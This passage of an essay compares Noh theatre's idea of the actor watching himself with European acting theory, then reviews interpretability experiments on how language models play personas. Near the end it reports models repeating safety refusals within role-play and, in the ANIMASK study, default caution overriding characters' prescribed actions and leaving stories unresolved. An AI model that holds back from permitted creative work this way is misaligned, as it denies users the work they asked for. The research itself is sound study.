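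The actors reported paying more attention to these signals than men without Noh experience did, scoring 3.4 against 2.4 on a scale from one to five. The instrumentalists, who perform sitting down, scored 2.7 and did not differ reliably from either group. But the actors did not claim to perceive the signals more accurately, scoring 3.95 on those questions against the outsiders' 3.9. The Kita actor with the crank-shaped path illustrates that paying attention to the body and reading it accurately are separate abilities.

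The results fit the idea that Noh actors watch themselves largely by feeling, but they don't establish it. The questions were about daily life rather than performing, and sensing a heartbeat is different from sensing posture. Actors with more years of experience did not have higher attention scores. Koike and Nomura suggest that such experienced performers may already have reached their limit. Perhaps people who attend closely to their bodies are more likely to stay in Noh, or actors answer as they think an actor should.

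The performers also wrote down what they keep in mind to perform successfully. They often mentioned repetition and accumulated practice, as well as calm and anxiety. One performer tries to settle his mind by considering conditions in the audience and the dressing room. Koike and Nomura do not report seeing oneself from outside as a theme, though the performers may still do it.

### Musicians and dancers elsewhere

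Performers who have probably never heard of Zeami sometimes describe performing in terms like his. For *Experiencing "Flow" in Jazz Performance* (2016), Elina Hytönen-Ng interviewed professional jazz musicians about their best moments. Some felt like a "medium" through which the music played without conscious effort. Others felt detached, as in an out-of-body experience, and one felt that he was "in the audience watching" himself play.

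That musician was not repeating a doctrine of Noh, so his report is some evidence that the experience doesn't depend on having read *Kakyō*, though jazz's own lore about great performances may have influenced his description. He might also have been wrong about how he looked to the audience, even though he felt he was sitting among them. Zeami wanted the actor to find and correct his faults, and a vivid sense of distance wouldn't be enough for that.

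Barbara Montero's *Thought in Action* (2016) is about this more useful kind of knowledge. It is a philosophical argument rather than a study with participants, though Montero danced ballet professionally before she took up philosophy. She argues that a dancer can feel how a movement would look, and that a viewer can see that a movement is beautiful because of knowing how it would feel to do it.

This second possibility matters for Noh because many of its spectators study chant and dance as amateurs. Kanze thinks people enjoy Noh most when they perform it, and doubly so if they also watch it. A spectator who has practised the slow turn in *Izutsu* may feel something of it in her own back as she watches. Actor and audience could then be of one mind in a fairly ordinary sense, since the actor knows from the feeling of the turn how it looks, and the spectator can tell how it feels by watching.

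Simon Høffding's *A Phenomenology of Musical Absorption* (2019) comes closest to addressing the puzzle about no-mind. Høffding interviewed the four members of the Danish String Quartet at length about what happens when they play. In one of the states he distinguishes, "ex-static absorption", a player seems to oversee the whole situation in every detail while remaining deeply immersed in it. These musicians seem to be describing double awareness, though they come from another tradition.

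However, Høffding suggests that the players may switch quickly between overseeing and immersion, rather than doing both at the same instant. Interviews can't easily show whether they do, because a musician who stopped to report his experience would no longer be playing. He has to describe it afterwards, when rapid changes may have run together in his memory. A Noh actor's testimony has the same weakness. He could check his shoulders during a pause, lose himself in the next phrase of the dance, and afterwards honestly remember having done both throughout.

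## Does European acting theory force a choice between immersion and distance?

European writers on acting have often treated becoming a character and watching oneself play it as opposites, which Zeami never does. Julien (2019), in *Stubborn Subject*, finds that who actors are and how they feel when they play a character have remained central to European and American discussion since the eighteenth century. If an actor has to choose between feeling a part and observing himself in it, then the double awareness that some musicians report is an illusion, and Zeami was asking his actors to do something impossible.

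### The case against feeling

The French philosopher Denis Diderot made the best-known case for distance in *The Paradox of Acting*, a dialogue written around 1770 but published only in 1830. Diderot argued that a great actor "must have in himself an unmoved and disinterested onlooker", and therefore needs judgement and no "sensibility", his word for the tendency to be overcome by feeling.

Diderot's best argument is that an actor who really felt his part could not reliably repeat a good performance. He would be passionate on the first night and worn out by the third, and he would fail at moments he had played brilliantly the day before. The great actors Diderot admired were the same every night, or slightly better, because they had worked out the part in advance and were copying their own best results.

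He also argues from precision. A mother's cry of despair on stage seems to come from the depths of her being, but it would ring false if the actress pitched it a fraction of a tone higher. She has practised it a hundred times, and she is listening to her own voice at the very moment she breaks the audience's heart. Diderot's actor has studied his despair in front of a mirror and knows on which syllable he will weep. (Zeami's rule about the word "weep" and the sleeve is just as exact.)

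Diderot illustrates the difference with two actresses at the Comédie-Française, the leading theatre in Paris. Mlle Dumesnil comes on stage without knowing what she will say, and half the time she doesn't know what she is saying, but she has one sublime moment. Diderot prefers Mlle Clairon, who knows every detail of her acting by heart by the sixth performance.

The case for feeling had appeared in print before he wrote. William Archer, in *Masks or Faces?* (1888), traces the dispute to a 1747 treatise by Rémond de Sainte-Albine, who thought that only people born to love should be allowed to play lovers. Archer sympathized with that side but found this absurd. The actor Luigi Riccoboni had put the case better in a poem on acting. He told performers to forget their four limbs, and perhaps the head as well, and to feel what they were presenting until somebody else's troubles seemed their own.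 Their arms and legs would then move rightly without art. His son François contradicted him, writing that if an actor lets one tear fall, sobs will choke him and he won't be able to turn to anger when the next line requires it.

Father and son agree that real feeling takes over the body, but only the father trusts it. If they are right, an actor does have to choose between immersion and distance, because he will lose control of any emotion he really feels.

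### Two selves on both sides

Diderot's own example is less simple than his thesis. He imagines Clairon resting on a sofa with her eyes closed, going over a part in her memory. She can "hear herself, see herself, judge herself", and judge the effect she will have. At such a moment, he says, she is two people, the little Clairon and the great Agrippina. He pictures her moving about inside an enormous figure she has made, and his other speaker compares actors to children who play ghosts in a graveyard by holding up a sheet on a broomstick. So even the unmoved actress is double, although she feels nothing for Agrippina.

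The French comedian Benoît-Constant Coquelin, who thought Diderot's paradox was simply true, made this division into a theory. In *Acting and Actors* (1887), he writes that an actor's first self reads the play and imagines the character. The second self is the material, ideally "a soft mass of sculptor's clay", and a great actor keeps it under tight control. The French version of the article, quoted in Lepore's *Echi diderotiani fin-de-siècle* (2024), calls the second self the actor's "poor body". Coquelin wishes it could become a delicious young Romeo, a hellish hunchback for Richard III or an impudent servant for Figaro, and ends the wish with "alas".

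The English actor Henry Irving disagreed with Diderot in his preface to the 1883 translation of Diderot's work. He thought Diderot's argument relied on assuming that sensibility must be wild and ungovernable. He believed an actor's mind should have "a double consciousness", in which the emotions have full sway while he stays alert to every detail of his method. Irving's example was the French tragedian Talma, who noticed how tears made his voice vibrate when he was deeply moved, and could then use what he had noticed. Bram Stoker, who managed Irving's theatre, recalls in *Dual Consciousness* that Irving once went on acting while others put out a fire on the stage. Stoker took this as proof of Irving's theory, though it could also support Diderot's.

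Both camps therefore described an actor who watches himself while performing. They disagreed about whether the part of him that performs has real feelings, which is a narrower question than whether he is immersed or detached.

Lepore thinks the quarrel between Coquelin and Irving had more to do with their craft and reputations than with Diderot's philosophy. It began when Coquelin complained that Irving's Mephistopheles struck picturesque poses. Coquelin's ideal was an actor who could play anything. The Italian tragedian Tommaso Salvini, who joined in with an article in 1890, wrote that feeling mainly guided him, and that he had never been any good in parts he didn't sympathize with and had long ago stopped trying. Henry James attributed some of Salvini's success to his cutting his repertory to five or six roles. An actor who can choose his parts like this can rely on feeling more than one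 who has to play whatever the company needs.

### Watching one's own tears

Salvini believed that an actor should feel the character's emotions, but in the same article he says that he lives a double life on stage. He weeps or laughs, and at the same time he analyses his tears and laughter so that they will move the people he wants to move. This is the most famous European description of double awareness.

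Salvini's article doesn't match what he had said shortly before. Archer reports him as saying that he criticized himself only when reflecting after the performance. Archer doubted this, arguing that nobody remembers a cry exactly enough to judge it an hour later, so some sense of approval or disapproval must have accompanied it at the time. Lepore thinks it likely that Archer's inquiry prompted Salvini's article. The inquiry may have led Salvini to notice something he had always done, or given him a new way to describe it. The same doubt applies to Noh actors who have read *Kakyō*.

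Konstantin Stanislavski, the Russian actor and director who co-founded the Moscow Art Theatre, is known as the great theorist of immersion. *The Actor's Dualistic Being* (2021) quotes the scholar Philip Auslander, who finds a tension in Stanislavski's teaching between wanting actor and character to fuse completely and basing good acting on the actor's own experience and emotions.

Zeami wants the actor to see himself from the audience's seats, while Stanislavski seems to want the actor's attention kept on the stage. Stanislavski wrote his textbooks as a student's diary. At the start of *An Actor Prepares* (1936), the student happily rehearses Othello in his bedroom for five hours. On the big stage he stares into the "awful hole" beyond the footlights, and the harder he tries to ignore it, the more he thinks about it. When the set goes up, he feels obliged to interest the audience, so he rushes,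 and his favourite moments pass "like telegraph poles seen from a train". His teacher later shows the class how to confine their attention to a small circle on the stage, so that they can be alone in public.

But the same book quotes with approval Salvini's remark that an actor watches his own tears and smiles. In the sequel, *Building a Character*, the student plays a spiteful critic and discovers that he has divided into an actor and an observer. To his surprise, the observer helps him, and he enjoys playing the critic more because he can watch himself do it. Stanislavski wanted to cure the fear of an audience, not self-observation. He also thought actors needed spectators, and compared playing without them to singing in a room with no resonance.

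### Archer's questions

Archer, a Scottish drama critic, thought that Diderot had based his theory on a few doubtful anecdotes and that nobody should generalize from one actor's experience. He wanted evidence from actors in small parts, such as the Player King, as well as from those who played Hamlet. So he sent actors a printed questionnaire, interviewed some of them, and drew on theatrical biographies.

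He avoided asking actors whether they felt their parts, because the word "felt" was too vague and he didn't expect most people to describe their own minds accurately. He asked instead about observable things such as tears, blushes, trembling and presence of mind, and interpreted the answers himself. Many people he wrote to never answered. The leading Paris critic, Francisque Sarcey, refused to publicize the inquiry, calling the method American and bad for both criticism and art.

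One of Archer's questions was about Diderot's story of the tragedian Lekain, who saw an actress's diamond earring on the floor during a violent scene and kicked it safely into the wings. Diderot's followers took this to show that Lekain felt nothing. Archer heard of about twenty similar rescues and no case of an actor in a passion stepping on a jewel. Nearly all his informants denied that such presence of mind proved an actor cold. Archer agreed, because strong emotion often sharpens attention. On this evidence, the Riccobonis were wrong to assume that real feeling takes over the body.

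In his question about divided consciousness, Archer broke his own rule by asking actors to look inward for examples of the "two or more strata of consciousness" that "must co-exist" in their minds while they acted. Critics objected that he had assumed the answer. He replied that he took the double action of the mind for granted, just as he would the fact that a man has two legs.

Archer's best description came from the memoirs of the actress Fanny Kemble. In the last scene of a tragedy, "half dead with crying", she noticed that her tears were spoiling her silk dress. She also worked out how much room her father would need to fall, and moved her train out of his way. Janet Achurch told Archer that she would catch herself thinking she had managed an exclamation better than the night before. Johnston Forbes-Robertson admitted to two layers, the character he was playing and the part of his mind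 that handled mechanical execution. The French actor Paul Mounet said that somebody inside him watched and listened. Sometimes the watcher got carried away by the performance too, and on those nights Mounet overacted. Zeami had warned against much the same thing when he described the sickness of a performance that succeeds too well.

Archer concluded that the real paradox of acting was "the paradox of dual consciousness". But he also reported that a surprising number of actors were not aware of any such doubling. Some found the suggestion insulting, as if he had accused them of not concentrating. Because his question pushed them towards saying yes, their denials deserve more weight than he gave them. Those who reported doubling were describing their performances from memory, so they may have been switching quickly between the part and themselves, as Høffding suspects of the string quartet.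 Archer's evidence shows that many actors who felt strongly could also control their performances, but not that every good actor watches himself or that anyone feels and watches at exactly the same instant.

### Michael Chekhov in the stalls

Michael Chekhov, a nephew of the playwright and a pupil of Stanislavski, went further than any of Archer's informants. In his memoirs he describes playing a clown called Skid for the director Max Reinhardt in the late 1920s. He was tired and calm, and during a long speech he found himself watching the clown suffer. He felt as if he were in the auditorium, next to himself and inside each of his scene partners at the same time.

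He later built a theory on such experiences, drawing on Rudolf Steiner's spiritual teachings. In *To the Actor* (1953), he writes that actors have a higher self that stands on both sides of the footlights. It creates the character and also watches it, shares the spectators' excitement and disappointment, and can sense their reaction a moment before it comes. Zeami's shite would need this ability as he waits on the bridge to sing.

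Michael Chekhov's account is the strongest evidence against the view that Zeami's idea has no European counterpart. But Chekhov already believed in Steiner's higher self when he wrote his memoirs, and that belief may have shaped how he described the experience. Feeling that he was sitting in the stalls also doesn't guarantee that he knew how he looked from there.

### What is left to Zeami

| | What the actor watches | Does he watch deliberately? | Where the audience comes in |
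|---|---|---|---|
| Diderot | His voice, gestures and timing | Yes | It feels what he only shows |
| Salvini | His tears and laughter | Yes, he analyses them | He wants to move it |
| Stanislavski | The character he is playing | Sometimes it just happens | It answers his feeling, but shouldn't distract him |
| Chekhov | The character, his partners and the spectators | Not with Skid | He shares its reactions |
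| Zeami | His whole figure, including his back | A pupil does; a master may not need to | He sees himself as it does |

Most of the Europeans watch themselves from their own position on stage. Achurch's standard was her own performance of the previous night. Salvini thought about the audience constantly, but as people he wanted to affect. Zeami asks the actor to share the audience's view of him and correct himself by it. Miss Wallis, one of Archer's informants, came close to this when she played in an unfamiliar hall with a bad echo. She listened to how her colleagues sounded, experimented with her own voice, and found the right pitch for the building just before the end of the first act, in the middle of an exhausting emotional scene. She corrected her voice by how it sounded in the hall, as Zeami's dancer corrects his figure by how it looks from the seats. Chekhov comes closer still, so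 this difference between Zeami and the Europeans is one of emphasis.

Zeami differs more clearly from these writers in his attention to the actor's back. None of them makes it a test of good acting, and they mostly discuss the voice, the face and the hands. The shape of the theatre must be part of the reason, since a European audience usually sat in front, but it can't be the whole reason. The Comédie-Française sold seats on the stage until 1759, so for years Clairon had spectators at her side, yet Diderot doesn't mention how she looked to them in his portrait of her. He was mainly interested in emotion and its signs. Zeami's passage is about dancing, where a bad line in the shoulders spoils the effect whatever the actor feels.

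Zeami also wanted an actor to perform without deliberate thought, in a state called no-mind. The playwright and actor Dion Boucicault described to Archer something that looks similar from outside. After many months in a part, his mind was always on other things. If he turned his attention to the part to act well, he forgot the words and had to think about something else to get them back. Zeami would have called this vacancy rather than no-mind, because the master actor he describes never stops paying attention. Forbes-Robertson's account is more like no-mind. If he saw a jewel on the floor, he said, the second layer of his mind would deal with it "without interfering with the first". Most of Archer's other witnesses describe commenting and calculating as they watch themselves. Noticing and adjusting without comment is more distinctive of Zeami, if he meant detached seeing and no-mind to go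 together.

Zeami and Diderot differ most sharply over what the actor and spectator share. "The actor is tired, you are unhappy," Diderot tells the playgoer. Only the spectator has felt the emotion, and "the deception is all on your side". In *Kakyō*, the actor knows how he looks by being of one mind with the people watching him. Zeami still wanted the actor's methods kept secret. His actor sees the figure on stage as the spectators do, but they do not know how he produces the effect. Diderot's actor has the same secret but does not need to share the spectators' experience at all.

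### "Japanese" and "Western" acting

These differences could be read as a contrast between two civilizations, a divided West and a harmonious East, but that reading is disputed. Yamazaki Masakazu drew a similar contrast in an essay introducing his and Rimer's translation of Zeami. The artist Frederick Franck, a devoted admirer of Noh, attacked it in *Zeami on the Essence of Art*, his review of the book. He argued that Yamazaki's comparison rests on "absurdly prejudiced notions" and overlooks both the ambiguity in Shakespeare and Ibsen and the ways Western theatre has been stylized too.

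Diderot supports Franck on the last point. He reports the English actor Garrick as saying that a man could play Shakespeare perfectly and not know the first principles of reciting Racine. For Diderot, truth on the stage meant matching an ideal type in speech, face and movement, and had little to do with everyday behavior. When he first saw Clairon at home, he blurted out that he had thought she was at least a head taller. A French tragic actor of 1760, drilled in a fixed manner of declamation, might have found *kata* easier to understand than Stanislavski's exercises. Europeans also drew such contrasts among themselves. Coquelin attributed his disagreement with Irving to the "genius of the two races", meaning the French and the English.

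Franck's picture of Noh is hardly more reliable than Yamazaki's picture of Europe. He admits that he didn't understand a word of the plays, and he experienced them as seated Zen meditation in motion. He uses Zeami to scold modern Western artists for their obsession with originality and self-expression, but leaves out that Zeami praised novelty and worried about losing a competition.

The German playwright Bertolt Brecht wanted audiences to judge a play instead of losing themselves in it. After seeing the Peking opera star Mei Lanfang in Moscow in 1935, he wrote that the Chinese actor observes himself. Brecht was using Mei's acting to support a European argument against immersion, and his remark does not help explain Zeami, who wanted to enchant the audience.

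Pinnington more carefully compares traditions of writing about art. Medieval Japanese treatises describe how to train an artist, with little analysis of finished work, and treat talent as less important than diligence and a good teacher. European critics have tended to analyse works and marvel at inborn gifts. This helps explain why Diderot and Zeami seem to address different questions. Diderot asks what kind of person makes a great actor and whether such a person is born with much sensibility, while Zeami advises someone who is already an actor on his dancing. Pinnington also warns against treating the Japanese artistic "way" as a single fixed idea, since Zeami's own son-in-law understood it quite differently.

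Plato's much older dialogue *Ion*, which predates the demand that performers choose between immersion and distance, blurs the contrast further. Ion, a professional reciter of Homer, says that his eyes fill with tears at the sad passages. He also looks down from the platform to see whether the audience is crying, because he will lose money if they laugh. Socrates concludes that Ion has no art and that a god speaks through him. *Zeami's Reply to Plato* argues that Noh answers this challenge, since its actors master a subject and their no-mind differs from the mindlessness of a man possessed. But Ion's remark about his fee suggests that he wasn't entirely possessed either, since he was watching the audience while he wept.

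## Is a network that plays a role immersed, detached or both?

Archer had to rely on what actors told him about their minds while they performed. Researchers don't have to rely on what a network writes about itself, because they can record the numbers inside it while it plays a part, change some of them and see how the performance changes. Such experiments suggest that a network in a role is partly immersed and partly its usual self. That doesn't settle whether it also watches itself, as Zeami wanted his actors to do.

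### Four tests

Zeami wrote for people who could feel their shoulders rise, and nobody knows whether a network feels anything. It is still possible to turn his account into four tests that assume nothing about experience. A network that played a character as Zeami's actor does would pass all of them:

1. It generates as the character, instead of describing or discussing the character.
2. Something of its default self, the Assistant, stays active while it does so.
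3. It represents how its output appears to others.
4. That representation guides the output.

"Represents" here means only that some pattern in the network's internal numbers changes with the thing represented, so a researcher could infer that thing from the pattern.

Suppose a ten-year-old girl asks a network to be a ship's captain and tell her about a storm. The network is generating as the captain if it writes "We lost the mast at midnight", but not if it writes that a captain might describe losing a mast. The Assistant stays partly active if the internal patterns that normally go with being helpful and reassuring are still present while the network speaks in the captain's gruff voice. The network represents how the story appears to the girl if its internal numbers carry information about, say, whether the drowning sailors are frightening her. That information guides the output if changing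 it would change what happens to the sailors in the story.

The requirement that the network generate as the character comes from Zeami's old man at the festival, and the two tests about appearance come from his passage on dancing. The test about the default self has the weakest basis in Zeami, who never tells an actor to keep in mind that he is a man playing a woman. But a character like the woman in *Izutsu* is unaware of the audience, so the actor needs something besides her perspective to take the audience into account.

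A network could pass some of these tests and fail others. It might speak as the captain with nothing of the Assistant left, like the possessed performers whom Zeami is supposed to have replaced. Or it might keep all the Assistant's habits but carry no information about its reader. The list omits no-mind because it is hard to say what would count as deliberate thought in a network without first deciding whether networks think.

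### Where the comparison strains

A network has no body, so it has no obvious counterpart to the feeling by which Zeami's actor notices that his shoulders are raised. It also has no dancer to accompany, but in some respects it is closer to the Noh chorus, which sits still and speaks the character's words in the first person while an actor dances.

A network has no lifelong apprenticeship either. Pinnington writes that Japanese practitioners understood their arts as paths through life, and Zeami expected an actor to keep becoming a beginner into old age. Developers train a network in stages and then release it, normally with its numbers fixed, so a failed performance doesn't change it. Part of the training resembles the Noh teacher's "that is wrong", since graders score the network's replies, but this scoring ends before the performances begin.

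The oddest difference is that a network receives its own performance as text, much as its reader does. To calculate each new piece of text, it takes in everything written so far, including its own words. Zeami's actor needs detached seeing because he can't see his own back, but every word the girl reads is also in the network's input.

That doesn't give it detached seeing, because the words are only half of what Zeami meant by the figure seen from the seats. The people beside the bridge look at raised shoulders and see a tired man. A network can take in every word of the captain's story and still have no information about how the story strikes a child at bedtime. Its reader also brings experiences that aren't in the text, such as the storm she was in last summer. Her reaction reaches the network only with her next message, whereas the shite waiting on the bridge can sense when the audience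 is ready and start to sing.

### Actors or authors?

People compared networks to actors before anyone could test the comparison this closely. In a 2023 *Nature* article (abstract reprinted in New Savanna's *Role play with large language models*, 2025), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play. This would let people keep using everyday words for minds, even about apparent deception, without attributing to networks human characteristics they lack. The proposal was mainly advice about how to talk about chatbots, and it left open what happens inside a network that plays a role.

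In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the stronger claim that a network learns to simulate many characters when it first learns to predict text, and that later training picks out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, a person talking to a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story that the network generates. In the paper's opening, they describe networks as "actors or authors" with a vast repertoire. Anthropic's summary page, *The persona selection model*, leaves open whether the later training also gives a network goals and agency of its own, apart from those of its characters. If it doesn't, there may be no actor behind the characters.

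In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that the model should be able to take on another voice or persona, as a good actor does, while its underlying values stay the same. This standard requires something of the default self to survive in every role. Experiments have to show how far networks meet it.

No published work seems to apply Zeami's detached seeing to a network's own role-play. The closest is Yokoyama and Hisano's *AIと考える人文学の教室*, a classroom fiction from 2025. According to a passage in it written by ChatGPT, the person who judges whether a machine can pass as human needs detached seeing.

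The phrase "actors or authors" blurs a distinction that matters here. An actor puts something of himself into a character, whereas an author can write a murderer's lines without doing so. If networks are like actors, something of the Assistant should appear in the characters they play, but this need not happen if they are like authors.

### A janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant inside the other characters a model plays. They studied Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chatbot model from Google, and repeated the main steps on Llama-3.1-8B.

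Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder. A network passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers. A single number is usually hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a set of about 65,000 per layer. Because only a few features are active at a time, people can often work out what one stands for, such as dogs or a formal tone, from the texts in which it is active.

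But a feature could accompany a certain kind of text without helping to produce it. To find out what a feature does, researchers use steering, which means adding the feature's pattern to the network's numbers while it writes, or subtracting it, and comparing the results. If x is the list of numbers at some layer, steering replaces it with x + α·m·d, where d is the feature's pattern, m is the highest activity the feature reached in the data, and α sets the strength and direction. Danilov and colleagues set α to 2 and −2. They chose these large values, which push the network well outside its normal range, to make the effects easy to see.

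They collected 42,500 samples in three settings. In 7,500 of them, a user said something to the Assistant that expressed one of 25 emotions. In 30,000, the user said the same kinds of thing to one of four personas: a record-shop janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot, or a dog called Poppy. In 5,000, the user asked for a story in which a character expressed one of the emotions. Each reply or story was about 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

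One user is overjoyed because an airline has agreed to pay for a broken luggage handle. The Assistant congratulates the user. Jamy wipes down a shelf, gives a warm smile and says that luggage handles can be a bane. The robot whirs, adjusts its optical sensors and finds human joy fascinating. Poppy wags so hard that her whole body wiggles. Jane congratulates the user in nearly the same words as the Assistant.

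Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were rare, equally active everywhere or dependent on the exact wording of the instructions. This left 108 features at an early layer, 225 at a middle one and 196 at a late one. They steered each feature on twelve prompts, had another network describe the effects, and checked a sample of its judgements by hand. A few features made a persona more like the Assistant. Some made it behave like the Assistant, for example by reassuring the user or asking whether there were any questions, and others made it describe itself as an AI.

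These features were also active, without steering, while the network played the four personas. Those for the Assistant's habits fired in 82 percent of Assistant samples on average and 57 percent of role-play samples. A feature for validating the user's emotions fired in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the Assistant and each persona. A feature that brings out the network's identity as something artificial fired in between 47 and 99 percent of samples, depending on the persona.

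In the stories, none of these features fired in more than 2.2 percent of samples, except the early feature for being artificial. The wider population of features showed the same division. The Assistant and role-play settings shared 30, 44 and 24 features at the early, middle and late layers, while the Assistant and story settings shared only 1, 7 and 4. On this evidence, a network resembles an actor when a user tells it to play a character, and an author when a user asks it for a story about one.

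Some of what looks like the Assistant persisting in Jane may be what anyone does when a distressed person speaks to them. Every role-play sample contains an emotional user talking to the persona, and a kind teacher would comfort that user whether or not a chatbot was playing her. The stories have no such user to reassure. Similarly, the core Assistant features were strongest in the robot, but a feature for being artificial ought to be active whenever a network plays a robot.

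The doubt applies less to Jamy and Poppy. Jamy is a janitor and Poppy is a dog, so neither role calls for an AI identity, yet features for that identity fired in their samples too. Llama-3.1-8B, which another company built, showed the same pattern. The Assistant's features fired in 56 percent of its role-play samples and almost never in stories. A cleaner experiment would put a user inside the story, or have Poppy talk to another dog.

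### Immersive Simulation Mode

Two of Gemma's early features seem to determine whether the network generates as a character at all. Danilov and colleagues treat them as components of what they call Immersive Simulation Mode. The opening feature works something like a switch and is active on only 1 to 3 percent of the text, mostly just before the reply begins. The speech feature stays active through stretches of the character's talk. In Llama, a single feature has a similar function. The table gives Danilov and colleagues' figures for the percentage of samples in which each feature fired at least once.

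| | Gemma, opening feature | Gemma, speech feature | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Jamy, the janitor | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jane, the teacher | 98.3 | 45 | 99.8 |
| The robot | 90.8 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| Poppy, the dog | 96.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Story, on request | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Story, continued from an opening | 20.5 | 100 | 85.8 |

Steering shows what the mode does. With Llama's feature turned up, a persona called Lyra, an elven archivist, says she is honoured to serve in the hallowed halls of a magnificent library. With it turned down, she says she is "an expert in information management, classification, and retrieval". She still has the right name and job, but she sounds like someone describing the character rather than speaking as her. Turning down Gemma's two features together had a stronger effect. The network often began with the Assistant's usual preamble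 and then attempted the character from outside.

This is good evidence that a network can generate as a character, and that this differs internally from talking about one. It also shows that immersion comes in degrees. The speech feature activated in fewer than half of the samples for Jane, the persona most like the Assistant, presumably because the network could play her without changing much.

So the Assistant's traits and the immersive mode are active together. In Zeami's terms, the performer has become the dog but is still present. But eleven of the 92 features that make Gemma's writing more vivid and literary also inhibit the Assistant. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed one of these, the writing went flat and the Assistant appeared, either commenting on the role or giving the character the Assistant's manner. Turning the same features up moved the network's internal state towards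 the personas, and turning them down moved it towards the Assistant.

Four other early features call up the Assistant as a commentator. When one of them is turned up, the network describes what it would feel like to portray the persona instead of portraying it. Three of the four could interrupt a persona that had already spoken. As a check, Danilov and colleagues also steered 50 random patterns at each layer. None of them brought out the Assistant, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the network strongly enough.

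The Assistant's habits, then, can stay active during immersion, while its commentary competes with immersion. Zeami would have expected this, since he thought a performance lost its effect once the audience could see the actor's mind at work, which he compared to seeing a puppet's strings. A persona who stops to explain how she should be played likewise exposes the work behind the performance.

This competition may be weaker evidence about networks than it seems, because Gemma and Llama could write only in the reply. Each sentence there either belonged to Poppy or commented on Poppy, so more of one meant less of the other. Fanny Kemble could worry about her silk dress in the middle of a tragedy because she didn't have to say so aloud. Finding out what happens when a network can reason privately before it speaks in character requires a different experiment.

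The immersive mode can also start when nobody has asked for a role. In Gemma's Assistant samples, the speech feature fired most often when users expressed stress (23 percent in one group of messages) or anger (16 percent). In such cases the Assistant sometimes wrote in a theatrical style, with stage directions. Danilov and colleagues then ran ten-turn conversations in which another network played the user. With twelve emotional openings, Gemma's speech feature rose almost at once to about 72 percent of its usual persona level and stayed there. Llama's feature started at zero and reached its persona level by the fourth turn. With twelve neutral openings, both features stayed near zero.

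Even with its immersion feature active, Llama kept repeating its safety refusals in three of the emotional conversations. Danilov and colleagues don't claim that their features are necessary or sufficient for immersion, and they tested two small models on short, emotional exchanges in English. A network that keeps up a persona for a whole evening may behave differently.

### Taking the persona away

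In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied longer performances from the outside. To find out how much of a character's behavior comes from the persona and how much from the network playing it, they removed the persona in the middle of a story and looked at what changed.

The researchers used twenty English short stories published in 2026 and twenty unpublished Chinese drama scripts, so that the networks could not have learned the endings. They stopped each one 50 to 70 percent of the way through. From the text before that point, they made a card for each main character, listing traits, manner of speaking, relationships, secrets and goals. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then played the characters from there. Other networks kept track of time and determined the consequences of each action, but nothing directed the plot, so the performers had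 to work things out during the performance, as in Noh.

The replays contained 3,846 decisions with consequences. Zhang and colleagues reran each one without the card but kept the character's name, location, factual memories and the story so far. A judge network sorted each action into one of five categories by how hard the character pushed: yielding, holding, pressing, opposing, or crossing a line by means such as force, theft or deception. It also read the card, without seeing what the character had done, and judged which category the persona called for.

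They analysed 2,824 of the decisions, leaving out characters who had failed an interview about who they were. The characters stayed within what their persona allowed 80 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model. These rates don't by themselves show thorough immersion, because at about three decisions in four the network without the card also did something the persona would have accepted. The card demonstrably changed the strength of an action in the direction the persona called for in only 7 percent of decisions under Gemini and 16 to 18 percent under the other five models.

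In one story, the network plays Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter in a town that has pumped its lake dry, who follows a woman whose touch makes cups pour water. When the network is given Sela's character card, it investigates and confronts people, whereas without the card it waits or approaches cautiously. It also plays Isolde Varne, who puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. The network describes this trait perfectly in every interview, but when the story calls for force it backs down, just as it does without her card. Across all the characters, the personas that the network described most accurately were no more likely to change how it acted.

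Cases like Isolde's retreat bear most directly on whether the default self stays active. When the persona and the default agree, nobody can tell which one produced the action. When the character does something the default would do but the persona forbids, the default has evidently influenced the action. This happened in 6 to 11 percent of decisions, which is too few to support the idea that the Assistant is making all the choices, but enough to show that the default sometimes affects them.

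The network's default, without the card, tended to be somewhat more cautious. When a persona called for crossing a line, such as by theft or deception, the character did so 80 percent of the time with the card and 66 percent without it. Part of the reason the second rate was still high must be that the network's input still included the story up to that point, which the card had already shaped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their figure for the card's effect as a minimum. Removing the card also doesn't make the network neutral, since it keeps everything it learned in its training as an Assistant.

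These percentages understate the effect on the stories. The original scripts resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 stories. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, and the most common ending was a standstill in which everyone kept their aims and avoided doing anything irreversible. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. The author has her accept, and two years later she is engaged to the man who made it. In all six models' replays, she neither accepts nor refuses.

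Zeami also told actors to hold back, but to strengthen the effect. The networks' restraint weakened it, making the stories flatter and cooler than the originals. Zhang and colleagues told the networks to be the characters and gave them no audience to please, so this isn't quite a failure of detached seeing. But it shows that a default self can shape a performance regardless of how the performance comes across.

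### One axis, thirty-one languages

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a single line with the Assistant at one end and the characters at the other, which is surprising if immersion and the Assistant's traits can coexist. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They then averaged each network's internal numbers for each role and looked for the direction in which the averages differed most. In all three models, roles such as evaluator and reviewer lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and wanderers towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the edge of the evaluators' end, beyond nearly all the consultants.

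Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a network's average activation as the default Assistant minus its average activation in the roles it fully played. Steering along this axis changed how fully a network took on a role. When they told Qwen 3 32B to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it replied that it had been born in São Paulo. When they steered it further, it began to reply in the style of a mystic.

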